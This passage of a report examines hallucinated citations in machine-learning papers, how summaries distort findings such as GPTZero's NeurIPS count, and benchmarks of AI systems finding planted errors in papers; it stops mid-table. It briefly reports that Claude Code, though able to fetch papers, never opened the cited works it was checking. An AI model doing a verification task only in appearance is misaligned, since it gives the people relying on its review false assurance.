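Their data stopped in August, so they projected the rest of the year by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly counts, and estimated a total of 146,932 for 2025. As a rough check, the four August figures add up to 12,738, and twelve months at that level would give about 153,000.

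PubMed Central makes up 64% of the August figure, but its figure of 8,140 appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample to the whole archive. The sample contains 19.2 million references over six years, or about 270,000 a month, and 0.27% of that is only about 700. The total of 146,932 false references is an estimate that combines measured rates with a projection and, apparently, a large extrapolation from a sample.

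The method also doesn't identify which unmatched references are false. If the background rate were 0.2% and the rise were 0.3 percentage points, 60% of unmatched references would be hallucinations and 40% ordinary failures. To test this kind of calculation, eight students searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each source. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of non-existent works was broadly consistent with the prediction.

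The estimate assumes that the background rate would have stayed at its 2022 level without language models. The rate had been fairly stable since 2020, which supports this assumption. The rise was also larger in the arXiv subfields where more abstracts looked AI-written (a correlation of 0.44). The count leaves out real titles with invented authors, and invented titles that at least three Google Scholar records already mention, because the method treats both as matches.

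The false references were spread over many papers, usually with only a few in each. Journals seldom removed them. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) individually checked the references in the final versions of papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security. Much interpretability research appears at the first three conferences. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the work didn't exist or its author list was substantially wrong. They did not count a wrong year or venue, a preprint that had since become a journal article, or small variations in names. Their definition is broader than Zhao and colleagues' in one respect, because a real title with the wrong authors can count.

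Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases. Russinovich lists five in the program's documentation, including Semantic Scholar and the computer-science index DBLP. If the database results are inconclusive, a language model searches the web. One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper.

Likely hallucinated references usually made up less than 1% of references, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two. Both figures can be true because each paper cites many works. If each reference had a 0.5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a paper with 50 references would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false reference and a 2.6% chance of containing two or more. Real errors cluster, since an author who pastes in one unchecked reference may well paste in several. Russinovich and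 colleagues found some papers with five or more.

Russinovich and colleagues report a much higher rate for NeurIPS than GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software and supplied Ansari's 100 cases. GPTZero found at least one hallucinated citation in about 1% of the same year's papers. It had people confirm each case it listed, while Russinovich and colleagues describe theirs as "likely". The true rate could lie between the two, and a careful writer would quote either figure with its definition.

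Hallucinated references also appear in other subfields. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe identified about 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. Most of the references that first looked suspicious turned out to be ordinary mistakes or valid variants.

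### How often does a real work fail to support the claim?

Quotation accuracy, meaning whether a cited paper supports the claim it is cited for, is harder to measure than whether the paper exists, because somebody has to read both papers. Most studies of it come from medicine, and their error rates may not carry over to machine learning. Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported claims more common than invented works, but their audit matches titles, so it couldn't detect unsupported claims.

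In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can catch citation errors. They had a language model plant three errors in each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, for a total of 45 per field. The errors were subtle (for example, a quoted value shifted by one standard deviation), clear (such as a method credited to the wrong work) or blatant (such as a reversed conclusion). They judged that a reviewer could notice 14 of the 45 machine learning errors from general knowledge of the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper, but only 4 of the 45 in astrophysics. To notice the rest, a reviewer would need to open the cited paper.

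| AI reviewer | Astrophysics errors caught | Machine-learning errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL, built to fetch cited papers | 47% | 53% |
| Claude Code, with detailed instructions | 27% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5, with the same instructions | 18% | 58% |

Zubeldia and colleagues' own system, SKEPTHICAL, had a large lead in astrophysics. In machine learning, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5.5 caught 58% of the machine-learning errors, or 26, so at least 12 of those must have been errors that supposedly required opening the cited paper. The most likely explanation is that the models remember much of the machine-learning literature. An interpretability paper that cites very recent preprints may be closer to the astrophysics case.

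Claude Code could have downloaded papers from arXiv, but according to its logs, it never retrieved any of the cited papers. People also skip this step when a reference looks familiar, so a checking procedure should require the reader to record the supporting passage.

Even SKEPTHICAL missed more than half of the astrophysics errors. It checks one statement for every 10,000 characters of text, up to ten, and then up to three more that look suspicious, so it may never have examined some of the planted errors. A person with limited time also has to choose which citations to check, and the best ones to choose are those that the paper's main argument depends on. Because the errors were planted, these percentages don't measure how often authors make such mistakes.

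### What arXiv and the conferences do about false references

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit papers with obvious signs of unchecked AI output, as The Next Web reported. These signs include hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks. After the ban, authors must have new papers accepted elsewhere before posting them on arXiv, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

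The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, quoted in CERN Courier (2026). A wrong year or a misspelt name would hardly meet that standard. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Their doubt has some basis, since Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in arXiv submissions got past its moderators before the announcement.

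In 2025, NeurIPS told its reviewers to flag hallucinations, according to a board statement in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. ICLR hired GPTZero to check submissions during peer review. The programme chairs of USENIX Security 2026 reported that they had rejected 21 of 1,181 first-round submissions without full review because they cited papers that don't exist.

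Publishers do much less once a paper is out. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of biomedical papers which found that publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers.

### Does a false reference discredit the results?

The NeurIPS board argues that papers with incorrect references are "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author may have asked a language model to format a reference from a partial description of a real paper. If the model got the details wrong, the experiment is unaffected.

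Dietterich concludes the opposite, that if authors didn't check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (quoted in ChatAI, 2026). GPTZero sells citation checks, but its chief executive, Edward Tian, gave Goldman a sound reason why citations matter especially in AI: results are hard to reproduce, and readers need to trace them back to something they can test.

Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who called false references "very much typos". He takes the remark as a sign that many citations serve no purpose. He proposes that conferences ask for fewer references, each relevant to a specific claim. He also notes that software that compares references with official DOI records could confirm that a cited work exists, but not that it supports the claim.

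Much of this disagreement comes from treating all references alike. One way to judge how much a false reference matters is to delete it, along with every statement that depends on it, and see what is left. If the invented work appears only in an interpretability paper's opening list of related research, the activation-patching results are unaffected, but if it was the source for a comparison score or the choice of ablation method, part of the argument has to be deleted too.

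Dietterich's argument is about care, so a reference that survives the deletion test can still be evidence of carelessness. Zhao and colleagues found that papers rejected by arXiv had more than four times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, which suggests that papers with false references tend to have other faults too. But arXiv's screening software looks for unusual bibliographies, among other things, so the screening itself accounts for part of that link. A better test would compare how often the results are wrong in papers with and without false references.

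In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. Correction seems enough if the authors can identify the real work they meant to cite and it supports the claim. Otherwise, the claim has no supporting source, and a checker should check the paper's other references and any numbers it took from them.

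## What goes wrong when research is summarised?

A secondary summary is any account of a paper outside the paper itself, such as a news story, a blog post, a survey or a digest written by a language model. Every summary leaves things out, which causes errors when a claim depends on the omitted words or when the writer fills a gap with a guess.

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much it can matter when a summary leaves out one condition. In September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test, showing it each new situation and passing on its moves. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike. The 99.9% came from its Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed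 to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

Both scores are correct, and so is the sentence "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3". But a reader will probably compare that number with other models' scores on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Someone who sees both scores without the harness names could also mistake them for before-and-after results. Writers need the 62.7% score to compare models. They can use the 99.9% score to describe what Astra can do with OpenAI's own software around it, as long as they mention the software in the same sentence.

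### How one count changed in the retelling

In January 2026 GPTZero published its list of hallucinated citations at NeurIPS 2025, which Ansari later classified. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, ends by recommending the company's citation checker, Hallucination Check, to authors, reviewers and editors. GPTZero sells this tool, so it has an interest in a high count, but it published every citation on the list, so outsiders can check them.

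Several news outlets retold the story, including Fortune (in Goldman's article), The Decoder (*Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*) and The Indian Express (*How AI hallucinations, fake citations are creeping into scientific research*, 2026). Another site reposted TechCrunch's *Irony alert*. Aggregator sites carried shorter summaries, including segmenta's *GPTZero Analysis Finds 100+ Hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 Accepted Papers* and an unsigned digest that reuses GPTZero's title, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*.

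| Version | Hallucinated citations | Papers containing them |
|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, subtitle | Not given | "At least 100" |
| GPTZero, main text | "100s" found, 100 confirmed | 51 |
| GPTZero, heading of the table | 100 | 53 |
| GPTZero, rows of the table, counted | 100 | 51 |
| The Decoder | At least 100 | 51 |
| TechCrunch | 100 | 51 |
| The Indian Express | More than 100 | "Over 51", then 51 |
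| Goldman | "Hundreds" | At least 53 |
| Ansari | 100 | 53 |
| segmenta | Not given | At least 100 |
| Unsigned digest | 100 or more in each paper | 53 |

Most of the disagreement began with GPTZero. Its subtitle refers to 4,841 papers and then to "at least 100 with confirmed hallucinations", so grammatically the 100 refers to papers. segmenta quoted the subtitle and repeated that reading. The main text has 100 citations "spanning over 51 NeurIPS papers", which probably means that the citations are spread across 51 papers. The Indian Express took "over 51" to mean "more than 51", then gave the number as 51 in its next paragraph.

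Ansari noticed the conflict and explained in a footnote that he had used 53 because the heading above the table gives that number. Counting the different titles in the table would have been a better check. The table listed 51 in June 2026, though the page may have changed since January. The Decoder attributes 15 hallucinated citations to the worst paper, for which the table now lists 13, so either The Decoder miscounted or GPTZero removed some rows.

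Goldman's "hundreds" combines two separate counts. Shmatko and colleagues write that the scan found hundreds of hallucinated citations and that they were publishing 100 confirmed ones. The 100 confirmed citations came from 51 or 53 papers. Nobody has published how many papers the larger, unlisted group came from.

The unsigned digest has the largest error. The phrase "53 papers with 100+ fabricated citations" could refer to the total across all the papers, but the digest's writer took it to refer to each one. That would mean at least 5,300 false citations instead of 100. The writer then claimed that papers with fewer than 100 false citations were left off the list, a rule GPTZero never used, and concluded that the true problem must be larger. The worst paper on the list has 13 false citations, and 22 of the papers have only one.

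TechCrunch reported that GPTZero had scanned "all 4,841 papers accepted" by NeurIPS, but the conference accepted 5,290, so GPTZero left 449 unscanned. The error has little effect here, since the 51 papers found to contain false citations are 1.05% of those scanned and 0.96% of those accepted. But 0.96% is only a lower limit for the whole conference, because nobody knows how many of the 449 unscanned papers contain false citations.

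TechCrunch and The Indian Express also describe the result as "not statistically significant". A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least as large. Deciding that requires a comparison and a test, and GPTZero did neither. Both outlets presumably meant that the share was small. They could correctly have written "about 1% of the papers".

### A percentage that nobody recalculated

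Shmatko and colleagues also write that submissions to NeurIPS "increased more than 220% from 9,467 to 21,575" between 2020 and 2025. The two counts are right. NeurIPS gives the first in its fact sheet for 2020, and NeurIPS gives the second in the one for 2025. The percentage is wrong:

increase = (21,575 − 9,467) ÷ 9,467 = 12,108 ÷ 9,467 = 128%

The later number is 228% of the earlier one, so somebody probably divided the later by the earlier and forgot to subtract 100%. A rise of 220% would have meant about 30,300 submissions. The Decoder and The Indian Express both repeated the 220% figure beside the two numbers that disprove it. Goldman avoided the error by giving only the yearly counts.

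All three outlets also repeated a smaller error, GPTZero's claim that each affected paper "beat out 15,000 other papers". Subtracting the accepted papers from the submissions leaves 16,285.

Shared errors can show who copied from whom. GPTZero and The Decoder both place the conference in November 2025, while Goldman, TechCrunch and The Indian Express place it in December, when the San Diego meeting took place. The Decoder evidently took its date from GPTZero, so its agreement with GPTZero on other details adds no evidence that those details are right.

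### Best cases, causes and missing hedges

Summaries can also present a best case as the typical one. Shmatko and colleagues claim that their tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but they say it wrongly flags genuine citations at a higher rate than it misses flawed ones. Goldman's article reports this as a company claim that the tool is "more than 99% accurate", which treats the better of the two error rates as if it covered both.

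When most citations are genuine, a tool can catch nearly all the hallucinated ones and still be wrong about most of the citations it flags. If 240,000 references include 300 hallucinated ones, a tool that catches 99% of these finds 297. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the genuine references, it adds 2,397 false alarms, so only 11% of its flags are right, even though it classified 99% of all references correctly. GPTZero had people review every flag before publishing, so the published list depends on their work at least as much as on the tool.

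Putting two findings side by side can imply a third that neither study reported. After giving the GPTZero result, the news aggregator daily.dev says that the surge in AI tool usage "correlates with" a 55% increase in substantive errors since 2021. The number matches the 55.3% rise in mistakes per paper that Bianchi and colleagues reported, but neither their result nor GPTZero's is a correlation between AI use and mistakes. Two quantities that rose over the same years may be unrelated, yet most readers will take "correlates with" here to mean that AI tools caused the errors.

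Ansari goes further and names a cause. His abstract describes papers with one or two hallucinated citations as "minimal AI use" and papers with four or more as "heavy reliance", but he had only counts of false citations and no measure of AI use. GPTZero's table includes a rough measure, because the company also scanned each paper's text and marked those that looked partly or wholly AI-written. It marked 22 of the 51 papers, but none of the four with the most false citations. The only two it marked as likely AI-generated throughout have two false citations each. This leaves "heavy reliance" unsupported, though it doesn't prove that more false citations mean less AI use, since detectors of AI text make mistakes and authors can write a paper themselves and still let a model produce the references.

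Hedges can disappear within a single paper. GPTZero defines the citations it looks for as ones that "likely resulted from the use of generative AI", and Ansari's methods section describes each as a "probable hallucination". His abstract drops the hedge and describes them as "100 AI-generated hallucinated citations". At least a few could have another cause. One citation combines the title of a paper on recommending products, DeepFM, with the authors, year and conference of a famous paper by Kingma and Ba. A person who copied the Kingma and Ba entry and changed only the title would have produced the same citation. Another lists its author as "Why Physically-Based Rendering", which looks like a title that ordinary reference software put in the wrong field.

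A summary can also treat one study as two. Ansari's idea, mentioned in the previous section, that a language model learned the false "Neuralrgb-d" reference from another paper seems to rest on this mistake. He gives the origin as a preprint called "NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment". GPTZero's table lists the NeurIPS paper with the false reference as "NFL-BA: Near-Field Light Bundle Adjustment for SLAM in Dynamic Lighting". These are almost certainly an early and a late version of the same paper. If so, the authors carried over their own mistake, and the case is no evidence that models inherit false citations from their training data.

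### Claims that nobody can trace

*The Failure Museum*, a chapter of an online guide to interpretability, collects stories of results that turned out to be wrong. In one, dated 2023, a team sets an MLP's output to zero and sees a model's accuracy at recalling facts fall from 95% to 60%. Another researcher then replaces the output with its values on other inputs, and accuracy falls only to 85%. The lesson, that setting an output to zero can exaggerate a component's importance, is sound, and it fits with Wang and colleagues' observation that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results. But the story names no team, paper or model, so readers can't check the three percentages and shouldn't quote them as findings.

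One of the stories also contradicts itself. It concerns an attention head in GPT-2 that seemed to find the subject of a verb. In "The cat that the dogs chase runs fast", the head attended from "runs" to "cat". According to the story, the head was really attending to nearby nouns, and it failed completely on sentences where the nearest noun wasn't the subject. But in this example the nearest noun before "runs" is "dogs", which isn't its subject, and the head still found the subject. Without a source, a reader can't tell whether the mistake came from the original researchers or the person retelling the story.

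The unsigned digest of GPTZero's list has the same weakness. It says that several researchers independently verified a sample of the citations, but it doesn't name the researchers. The museum's story about sparse autoencoders at least mentions SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests for them, which readers can look up.

### Limits that interpretability papers state and readers lose

The museum rightly recommends writing "a circuit for capital city recall in GPT-2" rather than "the factual recall circuit", because a model may recall birthdates differently. Headlines tend to extend a finding about one model to AI in general.

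In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. Their method, circuit tracing, replaces the model's MLPs with a more interpretable network and draws a graph of which features influence which others on a single prompt. They used it to argue, for example, that the model picks possible rhyme words before writing a line of verse.

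A year earlier, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million features. Anthropic summarised the work for a general audience in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*.

| Research | The stated limit | A retelling |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku | "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried" | VentureBeat's headline: scientists expose "how AI actually 'thinks'" |
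| Features in Claude 3 Sonnet | "a small subset of all the concepts learned by the model" | Anthropic's title: *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* |

VentureBeat's headline refers to "AI" when the research covered one model, and it presents a partial success as a general one. The figure of a quarter is also easy to misreport. It is the share of the researchers' chosen prompts on which the method worked, so it doesn't predict how often the method would work on ordinary conversations, or mean that the researchers understand a quarter of the model. They caution that even where the method succeeded, their findings cover only a small part of what the model does.

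The company that did the research wrote both the second paper's title and its limit on the same page, but the limit comes near the end, which fewer readers reach. A retelling of Anthropic's later introspection experiment can also easily leave out that its best model detected a planted concept only about 20% of the time.

### How often do summaries overstate research?

University press offices were summarising research long before language models were. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration relative to the papers: more direct advice to readers, stronger causal claims, and conclusions about people drawn from research on animals.

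| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the press release, which researchers usually see before it goes out. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news stories. Anyone writing about certain findings may be tempted to exaggerate them. In the GPTZero case too, the wrong percentage and the ambiguous subtitle both came from the original announcement.

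Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured overgeneralisation by language models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They had ten models produce 4,900 summaries of scientific texts and compared each with its original. They counted a summary as too broad if it dropped the group that a finding applied to, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. For example, a summary would be too broad if it changed "the treatment helped the patients in this trial" to "the treatment helps patients".

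The three worst models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking them to be accurate did not prevent this. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the newest in the study date from early 2025, so the result doesn't show whether models from late 2026 are better or worse.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and reported in their abstract that the models' were "nearly five times more likely" to contain broad generalisations. This figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. The odds are the number of summaries that overgeneralise divided by the number that don't, and an odds ratio is close to "times as likely" only when overgeneralising is rare. If 20% of the human summaries overgeneralised, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85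 gives odds of 1.21 for the models, which means 55% of their summaries would overgeneralise. That is 2.7 times the human rate. A careful summary would give the odds ratio or the two percentages, and leave out "five times".

### Writing a summary that survives checking

It helps to read the paper before other people's summaries, because the summaries' mistakes are easy to absorb. It also helps to note the measure, model, data, conditions and number of cases for each finding, since most of the errors above come from losing one of these. If the paper gives two values for the same thing, a summariser can check the data behind them, as with the rows of GPTZero's table, and report both values if the data don't settle which is right.

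The next step is to compare the summary's verbs with the paper's. "Found in GPT-2 small" shouldn't become "language models do", and "is associated with" shouldn't become "causes". Words such as "likely" should stay unless the writer has further evidence and cites it.

| Version that fails a check | Version that passes |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's context-management features. |
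| Submissions to NeurIPS rose more than 220%. | Submissions to NeurIPS rose 128% between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575. |
| Hundreds of fake AI citations turned up in 53 NeurIPS papers. | GPTZero, which sells a citation checker, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and listed 100 citations, in 51 papers, that its staff judged likely to be AI hallucinations. |
| Scientists have exposed how AI thinks. | Anthropic researchers traced parts of how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered selected prompts, and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. |

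The versions that pass are mostly longer. If there isn't room for a finding and its conditions, it's better to leave out a less important finding than to cut the conditions. Finally, someone who didn't write the summary can mark the passage in the paper that supports each sentence. A sentence with no supporting passage is either a mistake or the writer's own inference, which the summary should label as such.

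## Can AI systems find errors in papers?

AI systems can find many of the mistakes in a paper, but they miss others and flag some passages that are correct. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that point to real mistakes, and recall is the share of the real mistakes that it flags. A checker that flagged every sentence would have perfect recall but low precision. Measuring recall requires a full list of a paper's mistakes, which nobody has for a real paper, so most tests plant known errors and count how many the checker finds.

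### How many mistakes do published papers contain?

Bianchi and colleagues ran their GPT-5 checker over 2,500 published papers. They told it to look only for objective mistakes, ones with a clear right answer, such as wrong calculations, invalid steps in a proof, claims that contradict the paper's own results and references to the wrong equation. They told it to ignore novelty, experimental design, writing quality and grammar. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes. A second removed those it judged to be false alarms and marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result or mislead a typical reader.

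The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers. At NeurIPS, the number of mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Many of the mistakes were small, such as a robotics paper that gave 500 optimisation steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others were serious, including an invalid step that undermined three of the four main theoretical results in a 2020 paper on optimal control. The checker found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 31% of the NeurIPS papers.

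The manual check described earlier confirmed 263 of 316 flags, a precision of 83%. Bianchi and colleagues checked the flags themselves in 60 randomly chosen papers that each had at least one potentially substantive flag. They didn't sample papers with only minor flags, so the precision for those could be different. They also found it harder to judge how serious a mistake was than to confirm it. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the AI checker rated 76 as substantive and people rated 86, but only 62 were rated substantive by both.

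To measure recall, they took five of their own papers and made three copies of each, with six planted errors per copy. The checker found 60% of the 90 errors, ranging from 67% of the mathematical ones to 54% of the wrong cross-references. Together, the two measurements give a rough estimate of the true number of mistakes per paper:

real mistakes ≈ flags × precision ÷ recall = 4.66 × 0.832 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 6.5

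This assumes that real mistakes are about as easy to find as the planted ones, which may be wrong.

The rise at NeurIPS is too large to be chance, but it may not mean that authors have become more careless. Each year's average comes from about 100 papers with a standard deviation of about 2 mistakes, so its standard error is only about 0.2. However, NeurIPS only began requiring appendices in the main PDF in 2024, so the checker often had less to read in earlier papers. Bianchi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the first ten pages of each paper and still found a rise. But ten pages may contain more equations than they used to, so the number of mistakes per equation or per claim would be a better measure of care. They also measured precision and recall for all years together. If GPT-5 raises more false alarms on recent papers, or is better at finding their mistakes, the count would rise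 even if authors were as careful as before.

The checker also suggested corrections, and it correctly fixed 157 of the 240 identified mistakes (65%). The abstract gives this figure as 75.8%, but that is the share of its suggestions that were correct (157 of 207), which leaves out the 33 mistakes for which it made no suggestion.

### How well do AI systems find planted errors?

In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) planted errors in papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro list each paper's main claims, then rewrite passages to undermine one of them. They threw out errors that the model rated too easy or that a fresh copy of it could find. Only 5% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors survived. The final benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

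Five models then read the PDFs and returned up to ten suspicious passages per paper, the most important first.

| Model | Error found in first passage | Error found in up to ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 19.8% |

All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. GPT-5 returned about 8.5 passages per paper, so a person would have had to read about 22 passages for each planted error it found. Some of the other passages may contain errors that were already in the papers, which the scoring does not count.

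GPT-5's recall was 39% in Xi and colleagues' test and 60% in Bianchi and colleagues' test. The gap is mainly due to the errors each test used. Bianchi and colleagues included simple miscalculations and typos in formulas, while Xi and colleagues removed errors that a model caught easily. Recall figures are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors tested.

Some planted errors also turn out not to be errors. Reviewers accepted 110 of the 118 *FLAWS* errors they checked. In the test described in *Tampered ML* (2026), models choose the sounder of two versions of an experiment, one of which contains a planted flaw. Graduate-level reviewers examined 79 cases that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all got wrong, and judged the flaw invalid or ambiguous in 27. They made the same judgment in only 3 of 41 cases that all three models got right. Some of the models' apparent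 failures were therefore faults in the test.

The benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, described earlier for its citation errors, also contains numerical, mathematical and general errors, 357 in all. Its preprints are from 2026, and it tests newer models. Each model was run once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions.

| AI reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics errors found | Machine-learning errors found |
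|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | Detailed | 61% | 73% |
| SKEPTHICAL | Built in | 71% | 77% |

Detailed instructions made a large difference to the weaker models and also affected whether Claude Code used its tools. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts with the detailed instructions and found 91% of the numerical errors. With the one-sentence request, it had the same tools but ran no scripts, and found 42%. Two smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically on reviewing tasks found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

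Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms by running the same systems on unaltered copies of the papers. For most systems, fewer than 10% of flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical flags were false in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 91% of the planted mathematical errors in machine learning papers, so such flags are worth checking, even though most of them were false on unaltered papers.

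That 67% seems to conflict with Bianchi and colleagues' precision of 83%, since most of the mistakes they found were mathematical. But the two studies judged flags differently. Bianchi and colleagues read each flag themselves, while Zubeldia and colleagues used SKEPTHICAL's mathematics module, which works with algebra software. That module also helps produce SKEPTHICAL's flags, so it probably tends to approve them again, which would lower the system's false-alarm rate. Language models did most of the other marking, and a person checked their marking of detected errors on only one paper.

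Figures are another weakness, at least for older models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) planted 145 errors in 55 manuscripts submitted to ICLR 2026. Some made a number in the abstract contradict the results, some reversed a conclusion, and some misdescribed a figure. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed each manuscript with and without its figures.

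Qwen and Pixtral both found fewer errors when they had the figures. Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6% and Pixtral's from 18% to 14%. Both also scored the manuscripts higher. Telling the models to cross-check the numbers and figures raised the overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%. With that instruction, Pixtral found 25% of the errors with or without the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures still described them.

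The experiment doesn't show why figures lowered detection. Both models were more than a year old when the study appeared, so current models may do better. Before using a model to check a figure, a reader can test it by asking for a value they have already read off the plot.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together the systems found 93, so it helps to use several different ones. But using several also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Interpretability papers can also omit information, such as how many seeds the researchers tried or how they chose the examples in a figure.

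Testing on real errors is more realistic than testing on planted ones. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) describes a test on 26 retracted mathematics and computer-science papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone found more than half of the errors, and Google's tool found 26 (89.7%). But people had already noticed all 29, so the test doesn't show how well the tool finds errors that experts overlook.

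### Does it help to run the code?

All the checkers so far work mainly from the paper. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built a system for interpretability research that also runs the code. Their MechEvalAgent, built on Claude Code, answers 23 yes-or-no questions in three groups:

- **Coherence:** whether the conclusions match the results and the code follows the stated plan.
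- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether repeating the experiment gives the same result. The agent that repeats it can't see the original report, so it can't copy the answer.
- **Generalisability:** whether the finding holds for a new model or new data, and whether the method works on a related task.

They tested it on 30 research outputs. Ten were code repositories from human researchers. An AI research agent produced the other 20, ten by repeating published studies and ten by investigating new questions. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence of how often published human research fails.

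Three of the researchers evaluated the same outputs with the same checklist, one person per output, and recorded 87 failures. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of these and reported another 51 that the researchers hadn't.

In one of the extra cases, a report gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the experiment. The report didn't mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the human evaluator had noticed nothing wrong. In another case, a human evaluator criticised an unexplained switch to a different model, and the agent found that the code switched only if the first model failed to load.

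People also caught errors the agent missed. One report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 for a whole set of tasks, but a human evaluator found that the number came from a single translation task.

Nobody independently confirmed the 51 extra failures one by one. The person who had evaluated each output read the agent's assessment of it and rated their agreement from 1 to 5. The average rating was at least 4.7 in each group, which is encouraging. But the agent evaluated every output three times, and a single "fail" was enough to record a failure. People rated only the first run, so some of the 51 may come from runs that nobody rated.

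The count of 51 extra failures is also uncertain. Bai and colleagues report that failures found only by the agent made up 22.6% of all failures in coherence, 55.3% in reproducibility and 57.1% in generalisability. Working backwards from all the percentages in their breakdown, as in the GRIM test, gives at least 12 of 53, 52 of 94 and 4 of 7, which add up to at least 68 extra failures. They also analysed results by majority vote over the three runs, so the two counts may follow different rules.

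They tested two restricted versions of the system to find out what running the code added. The table shows how often each version agreed with the human evaluators.

| What the evaluator could use | Coherence | Reproducibility | Generalisability |
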